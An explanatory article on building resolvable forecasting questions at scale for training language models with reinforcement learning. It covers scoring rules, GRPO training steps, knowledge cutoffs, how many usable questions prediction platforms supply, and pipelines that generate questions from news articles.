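# Generating resolvable questions at scale for training AI judgment

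## What is a resolvable question, and why does training need thousands of them?

A resolvable question is a question about an event, with written rules for settling the answer and a date by which those rules will settle it. An example is "Will Russia and Ukraine sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026?" People have long forecast the answers to such questions in tournaments, and they can bet on them in prediction markets such as Polymarket. More recently, researchers have begun to train AI models on them. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, outputs a probability that the event will happen, and the training program rewards it according to how well that probability fits the outcome.

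The method addresses a gap in how language models learn. Much of their progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the reasoning behind correct results more likely. This requires a checker that works at the time of training, but no answer key exists when a minister judges whether a coalition will hold, or a company judges whether a competitor will cut its prices. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by the forecasting firm Mantic on the site of the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that such fields often also lack the data for ordinary statistical extrapolation, so forecasters have to research and reason case by case.

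Some events later settle such judgments. By 31 December, for example, we will know whether the coalition is still in office. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses such outcomes as training labels, so no human annotator has to write them. The method trains only the part of a judgment that a dated, public event can settle. It has no label for whether the coalition was good for the country. On questions that events can settle, AI forecasters already come close to professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin.

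### The parts of a question

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, print the ceasefire question in the form in which their model receives it. Its parts are these:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Wording | Will representatives of Russia and Ukraine sign a formal ceasefire agreement before 1 March 2026? |
| Forecast date | 3 December 2025 |
| Background | Summaries of ten news articles from 21 November to 2 December 2025, mostly on the US-led peace talks |
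| Resolution criteria | Authorised representatives of both governments must sign a written agreement by 28 February 2026. Informal understandings and one-sided pauses do not count. Official state sources or major international news outlets must confirm the signing. |
| Resolution date | 1 March 2026 |
| Answer | Withheld from the model; the training program stores 1 for YES or 0 for NO |

The forecast date is the cutoff for the information the model can use, so the background includes nothing later. The horizon is the time from the forecast date to the resolution date, here 88 days. The resolution criteria do the most to make the answer unambiguous. If they didn't exclude one-sided pauses, careful readers would disagree about whether a Christmas truce announced by Moscow alone counts.

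The resolver is the person or AI system that applies the criteria to later evidence. In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver is a separate language model that reads news published after the forecast date and never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the answers but do not favour any particular forecast. If nobody can apply the criteria, for instance because the promised data never appeared, the question is annulled (declared void).

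Reliable resolution criteria are harder to write than they look. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, instruct their question-writing system to define every relevant term, specify a start date and a time zone, and make sure that a source with the answer will exist on the resolution date. "Will Putin and Zelensky meet?" needs a definition of a meeting. "Will China and Taiwan go to war?" is easier to resolve if it replaces war with a measurable event, such as one side firing more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. A question about whether global AI investment will pass $150 billion "according to Gartner, McKinsey, or similar" probably fails, because such a report may never appear and certainly won't by the end of the year in question.

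Many training questions are much less detailed than this. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, includes one about the July 2025 football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid. The forecast date is the day before the match, the background consists of six source summaries, and the correct answer is NO. The one-line criterion is that the market resolves YES if "Real Madrid" occurs, so the model has to infer that this means a Real Madrid win.

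A resolvable question can have a short text answer instead of YES or NO. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trains a model on questions of this kind, for example who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko). The model gives a name and the probability that the name is right.

### Scoring a probability

Let q be the probability the forecaster reports and y the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference, (q − y)². It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Training programs maximise rewards, so researchers usually flip its sign. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln q after a YES and ln(1 − q) after a NO. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

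Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Reporting 70% gives a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% improves the score to 0.01 if the event happens but worsens it to 0.81 if it does not, so the average worsens to 0.25.

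| Report when the true chance is 70% | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.22 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.22 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity |

If the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who reports q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

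Not every plausible score has this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, the expected penalty in the example would be 0.7 − 0.4q. This is smallest at q = 1, so a model trained on it would learn to report certainty. Rewarding a model only for picking the right side has a similar problem. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that correctness alone does not penalise overconfidence.

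The two proper rules differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. If a model gives 0.1% to an event that then happens, it loses about 1 point under the Brier score and 6.9 under the log score. In the Thinking Machines post, Mantic found training with the Brier score more stable and suggests that its bounded range may be why. The choice seems to matter little for accuracy. In their study of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues trained the same model under five proper rules and tested it on 965 held-out questions. The trained versions had Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.173, compared with 0.186 for the untrained model. (Always answering 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved YES, would score about 0.204.) When they repeated the Brier and log runs three times each, the average difference between the two rules was about 0.001, smaller than the differences between repeats under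 the same rule.

### One training step

Most recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and the program compares the answers. Turtel and colleagues sample eight answers per question in the study of scoring rules and four in *Future-as-Label*. Each answer consists of written reasoning that ends in a probability.

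Take the Real Madrid question, which resolved NO, and suppose that the model's four answers end in 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. With the Brier score as reward, the step looks like this:

| Forecast | Reward | Reward minus group average (−0.135) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.095 |
| 30% | −0.09 | +0.045 |
| 40% | −0.16 | −0.025 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.115 |

The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the first two answers more likely and the text of the last two less likely. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the adjustment reinforces a careless argument that ended at 20% as much as a careful one that ended there.

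If Real Madrid had won, the same four answers would have ranked in the opposite order, and the training step would have pushed the model's forecast up. A single question therefore gives almost no evidence about whether 30% was a sensible forecast, and the model has to learn that from the balance of pushes over many questions. With the Brier score, the push on a forecast q is upward and proportional to 1 − q after a YES, and downward and proportional to q after a NO. If a class of events happens 70% of the time and the model forecasts 70%, it gets an upward push of 0.3 in 70% of cases and a downward push of 0.7 in the other 30%. Both products are 0.21, so the pushes cancel, which happens at no other forecast.

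The original version of GRPO also divides each result by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Recent forecasting work omits this step because it makes upward and downward pulls roughly equal in strength, so forecasts drift towards 0% or 100%, depending on which outcome is more frequent. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated the effect on 10,000 simulated questions with known probabilities. With the division, the model ended up at the lowest or highest probability available to it, and its calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) was 0.24. Without the division, the error was 0.002. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes, where the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. On real questions, *Outcome-based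 Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that 39.3% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division.

### Knowledge cutoffs and the model's future

The training step needs an outcome that the trainer knows and the model does not. One way to get it is to wait for the event. The system in *FutureWorld* (2026) collects questions every evening at 20:00, records the model's forecasts and looks up the outcomes a day later. Over five days of observation, about 36% of these questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Questions about elections or court rulings would take weeks or months to return a single reward, which Chandak and colleagues consider too slow for training.

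Trainers usually avoid the delay by asking about events that have already happened but fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end. If the data stop in the middle of 2024, the model shouldn't know about an event in March 2025, but the trainer can look it up. The trainer gives the model news up to a forecast date, such as one in February 2025, asks for a probability, and scores it immediately. Mantic's roughly 10,000 training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, after the cutoff of the model being trained, so a single run can cover all those months without waiting for outcomes.

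How well this works depends on the model's actual cutoff, which is often unclear. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), OpenAI declares a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model that Mantic trained, but tests of factual knowledge put the end of its reliable knowledge at September 2023, and the model gives September 2021 when asked. Asking a model whether it knows an outcome is also unreliable. In one case reported in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 answered that it did not know an outcome and then produced the correct value. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as a strict upper bound on the cutoff, since a model's weights cannot contain information about events after their publication.

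Not all training sets keep to that bound. Ye and colleagues train only on events from after their model's public release in July 2025. Chandak and colleagues use Qwen3 models, which have no official cutoff. They train on news up to the models' release in April 2025 and test on the following months. Their test questions therefore meet the bound, but the models' pretraining data may already contain the answers to some of the training questions. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model may recall the outcome of such a question instead of reasoning towards it. Rewarding recall is presumably useless at best.

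Question sets also lose value over time, because each new generation of models has a later cutoff, and some events that came after an older model's cutoff fall before the new one. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues emphasize their general recipe over their dataset. Trainers need a supply of fresh questions as well as a large stock.

### How many questions

Bosse and colleagues call forecasting "sample-hungry" because the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, and we observe only one outcome drawn from it. In mathematics, by contrast, a problem has one right answer, and a single check shows whether the model found it.

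Telling two similar forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who reports 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who reports 60% has 0.22, where lower is better. This average advantage of 0.01 is small compared with the difference on any one question. The 70% forecast is ahead by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 if the event happens and behind by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.09, so the standard error of the average over n independent questions is 0.09/√n. It takes about 340 questions for the 0.01 advantage to equal two standard errors. With only 100 questions, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about 12% of the time.

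Simulations with a more realistic spread of probabilities give similar results. In *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* (2023), Bosse generated events with known probabilities and compared a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts contained random errors. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of runs. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that separating a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. All these figures assume independent questions, and ten questions about the same peace talks may provide little more information than two or three.

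Training a forecaster involves the same noise as comparing two finished ones, although 340 is not a minimum size for a training set. If a model answers 60% to events with a 70% chance, each outcome pulls it either 0.4 upwards or 0.6 downwards, and the average pull is only 0.1 in the right direction. The model also has to learn to balance these pulls on questions about central banks, football clubs and ceasefire talks, with both strong and weak evidence in each area. Chandak and colleagues add that yes-or-no questions give especially noisy rewards, because poor reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time.

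Sampling more answers to each question does not help much with this. The Thinking Machines recipe draws 32 forecasts for each of 16 questions per step, which makes 512 forecasts but still only 16 outcomes. Ye and colleagues turn 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks by asking about each event at several forecast dates. This can teach a model how to update a forecast as news arrives, and in their experiments it improved results over using a single date, but all tasks about one event share its outcome. Trainers also can't keep reusing the same questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because on later passes it began to memorise what had happened.

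A model can improve with only about a thousand training questions. The Thinking Machines recipe trains one model on 1,024 questions, going through them twice, and lowers its Brier score from 0.200 to 0.171 on 256 later questions. The improvement was not steady, and 32 steps before the end of training the score had risen back to 0.193. Other published runs are larger, with 5,120 questions in *Future-as-Label*, 7,076 in the study of scoring rules and 52,183 in the work of Chandak and colleagues.

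Question sets of this size come from three sources. People write questions for prediction platforms, which record the outcomes. Automatic pipelines write questions from news articles. Templates and other synthetic methods produce more, for example by putting new dates and thresholds into a fixed sentence. In their largest run, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues combined 10,000 Polymarket questions with 100,000 program-generated questions.

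## How many usable questions do prediction platforms supply?

Prediction platforms have published tens of thousands of questions with recorded outcomes, but only a small share are suitable for training. Many concern someone's private life, many attract almost no forecasters, and others resolved before the model's knowledge cutoff. Three training sets that researchers built from market questions in 2026 each contain about 1,300 to 3,600 items.

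### Who writes and settles the questions

People on Metaculus submit probabilities and compete on accuracy. Users and staff write the questions, and moderators check them. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) studied a Metaculus tournament that included GPT-4 among the forecasters. Moderators vetted the tournament's questions and aimed to resolve them consistently.

Manifold uses play money, and anyone can open a question about anything. The person who opened the question usually settles it, although the site can overrule the answer. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Manifold's help page lists personal uses, such as betting that you will reach a goal while others bet against you, ahead of news. A personal question like "Will I go to the gym today?" has a definite answer, but no news article would help a model forecast it.

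Users of Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money, mostly on questions written by the platforms' staff. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, settles its own contracts. Polymarket has long referred disputed answers to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token. With money at stake, the criteria can be very detailed. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, reprints a Polymarket question on whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. Air, drone and missile strikes count, but intercepted missiles, artillery fire, cyberattacks and actions by proxy groups do not. Even so, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets wrongly or controversially.

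### What a trainer downloads

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected questions from five platforms through APIs and by scraping web pages. A typical record is a Metaculus question on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. It contains the question's wording, a paragraph of background, the resolution criteria, the answer (YES) and the history of the crowd's forecasts, which started at about 73%. It also gives the dates the question opened (17 April), was due to close (30 April) and resolved (20 April, when the rocket flew).

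Market data need more interpretation. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) infers the answers to Polymarket questions from the final price of a YES share, which pays one dollar if the event happens. It records YES if the share ended at 99 cents or more and NO if it ended at one cent or less.

Markets also split one event into many questions. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) includes a Kalshi event with 23 contracts on Bitcoin's daily high, all settled by a single price. The number of events is therefore a better measure of supply than the number of questions. The data behind the Thinking Machines recipe cover 869 events, which expand to 5,232 yes-or-no questions. The median event has two questions, but a few have more than 100.

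### The early datasets

For *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) gathered every available question from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell (later INFER). They preferred these sites because experienced forecasters write the questions. By contrast, an earlier dataset written by paid crowdworkers included the question "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?"

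The resulting dataset, Autocast, had 6,707 questions, but only 3,722 had resolved. The 907 that resolved from mid-2021 on were for testing, and the other 2,815 were for training. Adding negated versions of the true-or-false questions to balance the answers raised the number of resolved questions to 5,703 but added no new events. The best model got 65% of the true-or-false test questions right, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing.

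Two years later, Halawi and colleagues started with seven times as many questions and kept 11% of them:

| Platform | All questions | Yes-or-no questions | Kept | Kept as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 24,284 | 20,319 | 1,725 | 7% |
| Polymarket | 12,689 | 7,123 | 599 | 5% |
| Metaculus | 8,881 | 4,862 | 2,081 | 23% |
| Good Judgment Open | 2,592 | 1,168 | 1,005 | 39% |
| INFER | 308 | 192 | 106 | 34% |
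| Total | 48,754 | 33,664 | 5,516 | 11% |

A language model first flagged items that were not real forecasting questions, such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?" and "Heads or tails". The researchers then removed the remaining ill-defined questions by hand, along with those that had few forecasts or little trading. They split multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones and dropped every question that was open on 1 June 2023, the boundary between training and test data. This left 3,762 questions for training. Manifold and Polymarket supplied 76% of the original questions but only 42% of those kept.

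### What popularity filters throw away

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that Manifold resolved between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month in the second half of 2024. More than half of each month's questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Trainers often use a minimum like this to remove questions that nobody cares about, but many of the rejected questions are reasonable.

The filter disproportionately removes questions that resolve quickly, because they have less time to attract forecasters. If a typical sound question attracts one new forecaster a day, a minimum of 12 forecasters rejects every such question that lasts less than 12 days, including one that opens on Tuesday about a parliamentary vote on Thursday. A language model that reads the question text, like the one Halawi and colleagues used, can remove the questions about gym visits without rejecting others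 for being short. Popularity matters more when the trainer also wants to use the crowd's forecast, because a price set by three traders carries little information.

Metaculus has fewer personal questions but is much smaller. Chandak and colleagues collected its questions from May to mid-November 2025 and removed those about stock prices, those about other Metaculus forecasts and those with little activity. That left 449 questions, or about 70 a month.

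### More markets, fewer usable events

Polymarket grew quickly in 2026, but the supply of usable events did not grow with it. Ye and colleagues applied the same filters to two periods, counting only events that opened and closed within the period:

| Events remaining after each filter | June 2025 to February 2026 | March to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened and closed in the period | 13,671 | 13,920 |
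| Lasted at least eight days | 9,051 | 7,590 |
| Steady trading on most days | 1,965 | 423 |
| Outcome not obvious throughout, and price moved | 1,777 | 378 |
| Enough evidence in the news archive, and no sign of the outcome | 1,338 | 230 |

The number of events rose from about 1,500 a month to 4,600, while the number that passed every filter fell from about 150 a month to 77. Most of the loss came from the trading requirement, which for a yes-or-no market was at least six trades and 200 shares a day on 80% of its days. Some of the decline may come from the shorter second period, which excludes any event that ran for more than three months.

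These filters are strict because Forecast-Dojo has models forecast each event on several dates and compares them with the market price each time. A trainer who needs only one forecast per question and no market price could keep many of the short or thinly traded events.

Ye and colleagues used the 1,028 events from August 2025 onwards for their own training experiment, because their base model came out in July. They also used these events for ALPHABET. In the experiment, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the research and forecasts of a larger model. On the 230 later events, the Qwen model's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2 because many events have more than two options. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.771, so training took the model from worse than a uniform guess to slightly better. The market scored 0.498.

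### Two thousand Polymarket questions

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) filtered less strictly and kept 2,113 Polymarket questions for training and 265 later ones for testing. Each had at least $5,000 in trading volume. The forecast date was 7 to 90 days before resolution, and the market price on that date was between 10% and 90%, which excludes questions that traders considered nearly settled. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was trained for one pass over the training questions, using its own web searches and the Brier score as reward.

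On the test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, and Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger Anthropic model from late 2025, had a score of 0.256. This gap is far too small to support Afifi and colleagues' claim that the trained model beats the frontier. If the two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points and lie around 50%, their scores on a single question differ by about 0.1 in either direction. Over 265 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√265, or about 0.006, which is three times the gap. It would take about 10,000 independent questions for a gap of 0.002 to equal two standard errors.

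Both models scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The market did better, at 0.189, so the questions were at least partly predictable, although traders may have had information that the models' search tools did not find.

The comparison with the untrained model is more informative. Training on about 2,000 questions reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast from 79% to almost 100%.

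### The crowd's forecast

Besides outcomes, platforms supply a crowd forecast for almost every question, and these forecasts are hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and combined several forecasts. Its Brier score on their test questions was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better). In *Forecast-Dojo*, all 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested did worse than the market, even with research tools.

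However, a model that can see the market price may learn to copy it. Suppose the price implies a 70% chance of an event, and that probability is correct. A model that repeats 70% will score better on average than one that does its own research and arrives at 60%, so training favours copying. But copying doesn't help a company that asks about its own product launch, because there is no market for that question.

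Afifi and colleagues tested models with and without access to the market price. Models that could look up the price scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat the market. Without the price, the scores of the large commercial models worsened by 0.055 to 0.075 on the same questions. This difference is several times larger than any effect of training in the study, so a comparison between two models means little if only one has access to the price.

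Trainers therefore usually leave prices out of the prompt, and Afifi and colleagues also block prediction-market sites in the model's searches. But a model could still have read the crowd's forecasts in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting and explaining their reasoning there since May 2023. The paper suggests giving models past prices and measuring how much the models' forecasts improve on them.

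A third option is to hide the price from the model but use it as the training target. An outcome is either 0 or 1, whereas a price of 70% is roughly the probability the model should have given. The price is also available before the event resolves. In 2022, Zou and colleagues used the average of the crowd forecast and the outcome as the target. Levy dropped the outcomes and trained small Qwen models on the current prices of the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest volume.

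Levy first tested the idea on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model's reward depended on how close it came to the correct answer. In another, if the correct answer was 40, the program drew YES with a 40% chance and NO otherwise, then scored the model against the draw. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of the problems right in the first version and 65% in the second. It reached 67.5% when rewarded only for correct formatting, so at this scale training on random outcomes was worse than rewarding formatting alone.

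On the Polymarket questions, the smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on a logarithmic score against the market price, where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored −0.62. The small model learned to reproduce the market's judgment from a short news summary, but the market price it was trained to match can be wrong. The study did not score these forecasts against outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the small model predicts events better than Claude.

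Levy also trained models on the outcomes of resolved Manifold and Metaculus questions, and they learned to answer 50% to everything. This is weak evidence against training on outcomes, because the models had to look up old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of receiving a summary, and because training still divided rewards by their standard deviation, which distorts probabilities. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the division weakens the outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues successfully trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of prediction-market questions without the division.

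### The shrinking stock

A question is usable if it resolved between the model's knowledge cutoff and today. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that this window is getting shorter because developers now train on data from closer to the release date and replace their models sooner.

Model cutoffs rule out many of the questions in existing datasets. Starting in August instead of June 2025 removed 310 of Forecast-Dojo's 1,338 training events. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in its evaluation, has a declared cutoff of 16 February 2026. Almost none of the training events would be safe for that model, since all of them closed before 1 March. All 5,516 questions from Halawi and colleagues are too old for it, because they date from 2024 or earlier.

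New questions replace the old ones slowly. Between 77 and 150 events a month passed Forecast-Dojo's filters. At that rate, a model six months past its cutoff would have about 460 to 900 events, none of which could have a horizon longer than six months. The same limit applies to test sets. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses 126 Polymarket questions from a six-day period.

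Some teams now reserve platform questions for testing and generate their own for training. For the work described in the Thinking Machines post, Mantic generated training questions with a language-model pipeline and tested the trained model on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. It did not use the more recent autumn tournament because its questions separated strong forecasters from weak ones less clearly.

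## How is a news article turned into a question whose answer is already known?

News outlets report far more events than prediction platforms ask about. In answer-first generation, a language model reads an article about something that has happened and writes a question that someone could have asked beforehand. The article supplies the answer, so nobody has to wait for the event or search for the result. But because the model writes the question after reading the outcome, it can easily include details that reveal the answer.

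### Daily Oracle

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used this method to build Daily Oracle, a set of 31,510 questions about events from 2020 to 2024. They built it to test how much models' predictions worsen as their training data ages, not to train models.

For each day, the program takes six articles, three at random and three on topics in the news. A language model summarises each article and drops those that report no new events, such as opinion pieces about the past, so that the publication date can serve as the resolution date. GPT-4 or GPT-4o then writes two yes-or-no questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and two multiple-choice questions, for which it invents three wrong options. A cheaper model grades each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including whether the answer is correct and whether anyone could have known it before publication.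 A question needs at least 13 of the 14 points to be kept.

Six articles a day yield at most 24 questions, and an average of 17.2 passed, so the grading removed no more than 28%. Some poor questions got through, including one that asks how many US states the total solar eclipse of 8 April 2024 will cross, "as reported by February 2024", although astronomers had calculated the path years before. When four people graded 60 questions, the model's decisions to keep or reject matched their consensus 85% of the time. However, the four often disagreed (the agreement score was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the consensus is a weak standard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that simple classifiers could get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

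### From a live blog to a training question

A year later, Chandak and colleagues built OpenForesight, a training set of questions without answer options. The question about Ukraine's prime minister, for example, came from the Guardian's live blog of 17 July 2025, which reported that parliament had confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko.

A first model, the question writer, proposes up to three questions from the article. Each answer must be one to three words long, appear verbatim in the article and not be a number. The event must have already happened, but the question must be in the future tense. In this example, the question is who will be confirmed as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The only background given is that parliament is scheduled to vote on the appointment. Under the resolution criteria, the source is parliament's official announcement and the answer must be the person's full name.

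A second model, the checker, then reads the question alongside the article. It rejects questions that the article does not clearly answer or that have more than one correct answer. The question about the prime minister passes because parliament confirms only one, but "Who will announce a new partnership?" fails if the article lists several. If several questions from an article pass, the checker keeps the one whose outcome matters to the most people.

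Next, the checker looks for the answer in the background and the resolution criteria. If the background had mentioned a vote on Svyrydenko's nomination, the checker would have had to replace the name with something generic. It is instructed not to change the question's title. A program then searches the whole question for the exact answer and discards the question if it finds a match. A title that only hints at the answer can pass both steps.

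The model that writes the question also proposes a resolution date. The program uses either that date or the article's publication date, whichever is earlier, since an article cannot report a future outcome. If the Guardian had reported the vote on 20 July and the model had proposed 17 July, the program would have kept 17 July, the correct date. If the model had missed the date of the vote and proposed one after 20 July, the program would have used 20 July.

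### From 745,000 questions to 52,000

The Ukraine question belongs to a small validation set, which Chandak and colleagues used for comparing design choices. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the questions in this set. For the much larger training set, they used cheaper open-weight models:

| Stage | Model or tool | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Write three questions for each of 248,321 articles | DeepSeek-v3 | 744,963 |
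| Check that the article settles the question | Llama-4-Maverick | 295,274 |
| Choose one question per article | Llama-4-Maverick | 157,260 |
| Repair or discard questions that contain the answer | Llama-4-Maverick and a text search | 150,500 |
| Remove unwanted answer types, mainly numbers | Filter | 62,279 |
| Remove questions that resolved before 2024 | Filter | 52,183 |

The first check removed 60% of the questions, most often because the article did not give an unambiguous answer. About 40% of the articles had no valid question left.

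Although the instructions warned at length against leaking the answer, over 40% of the questions that reached the repair stage contained it word for word. The checker fixed or rejected about 90% of these and the text search removed the rest, so the stage eliminated fewer than 7,000 questions.

The filter for answer types removed many more, about 88,000, even though the instructions for both models already forbid numerical answers. The models apparently broke this rule very often.

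As a final check, Chandak and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-32B, the finished questions and their source articles. It answered 95% correctly, so the recorded answers nearly always match the articles. This check doesn't test whether anyone could have forecast the answers.

The training set cost about $2,200, or four cents per finished question. o4-mini-high produced 207 questions from 500 Guardian articles, or 41 per 100, while DeepSeek-v3 produced 25 per 100 before questions from 2023 were removed. However, o4-mini-high cost about ten times as much. Because cheap articles are plentiful, it makes sense to use the cheaper model for a training set and discard more. The 302 questions in the final test set cost about $800, or $2.65 each, because a model with web search also checked them. Computing time was a larger part of the effort than question writing. The final training run took about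 1,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, and all experiments together took about 20,000.

### Why not use a search engine?

Search engine date filters are an unreliable way to find background news from before the forecast date.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether search engines' date filters keep out later information, using 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set Google's filter to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade them for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

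Many websites update old pages without changing the date. Others show new material beside old articles. When the researchers searched for evidence on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned an article from 2016. The article's text didn't reveal the answer, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Pages that reveal the answer make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. On 93 questions with at least one such page, GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.108 when it read the pages with strong clues and 0.242 when it read only clean pages. In training, pages that reveal the answer would reward the model for finding it instead of forecasting it.

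Chandak and colleagues therefore take both the source articles and the background news from Common Crawl News, a public archive of monthly snapshots of news sites. An article in a snapshot stays as it was when the archive's crawler collected it. For each question, a retrieval program searches about a million articles for relevant passages and ignores everything from the last month before the resolution date. For the Ukraine question, this gap excludes the news of 14 July that President Zelensky had proposed Svyrydenko. During training, the model receives zero to five passages, so it learns to work with different amounts of evidence.

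Articles retrieved from the archive can still hint at later events, because newer information can affect how they are ranked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that a search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. OpenForesight's retrieval program ranks old articles with a recent language model, so it could have the same bias.

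### Bad questions can make a model worse

To test whether the filters matter, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on three versions of the data with the same settings. The first version contained 30,000 questions straight from the question writer, and training on it made the model worse at forecasting. The second contained 30,000 questions after leak repair but without the other filters, and training on it improved the model. The third contained only 10,000 questions, which had passed every filter, and it led to higher accuracy and better probabilities than the second in a third of the training steps.

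The first result probably occurred because the model learned a shortcut. If the background often contains the answer, training rewards the model for copying a prominent name from the prompt and giving it a high probability. On a clean question, this habit produces a confident wrong answer. *Curating the Future*, the version of the paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, emphasizes this finding more and presents careful curation as the step that makes the data useful.

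The evidence for the other filters is weaker than for leak repair. All 10,000 questions in the third version came from Forbes, so if the larger sets drew on all five outlets, part of the advantage may be due to the source. The validation set also has only 207 questions, so at an accuracy of about 20%, the standard error is almost three percentage points.

### More questions, better forecasts

Chandak and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on subsets of different sizes. Its accuracy and the quality of its probabilities improved with more questions and had not leveled off at the full set of 52,000. Accuracy on the test set rose by about 25 percentage points in total, which put the model ahead of Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters.

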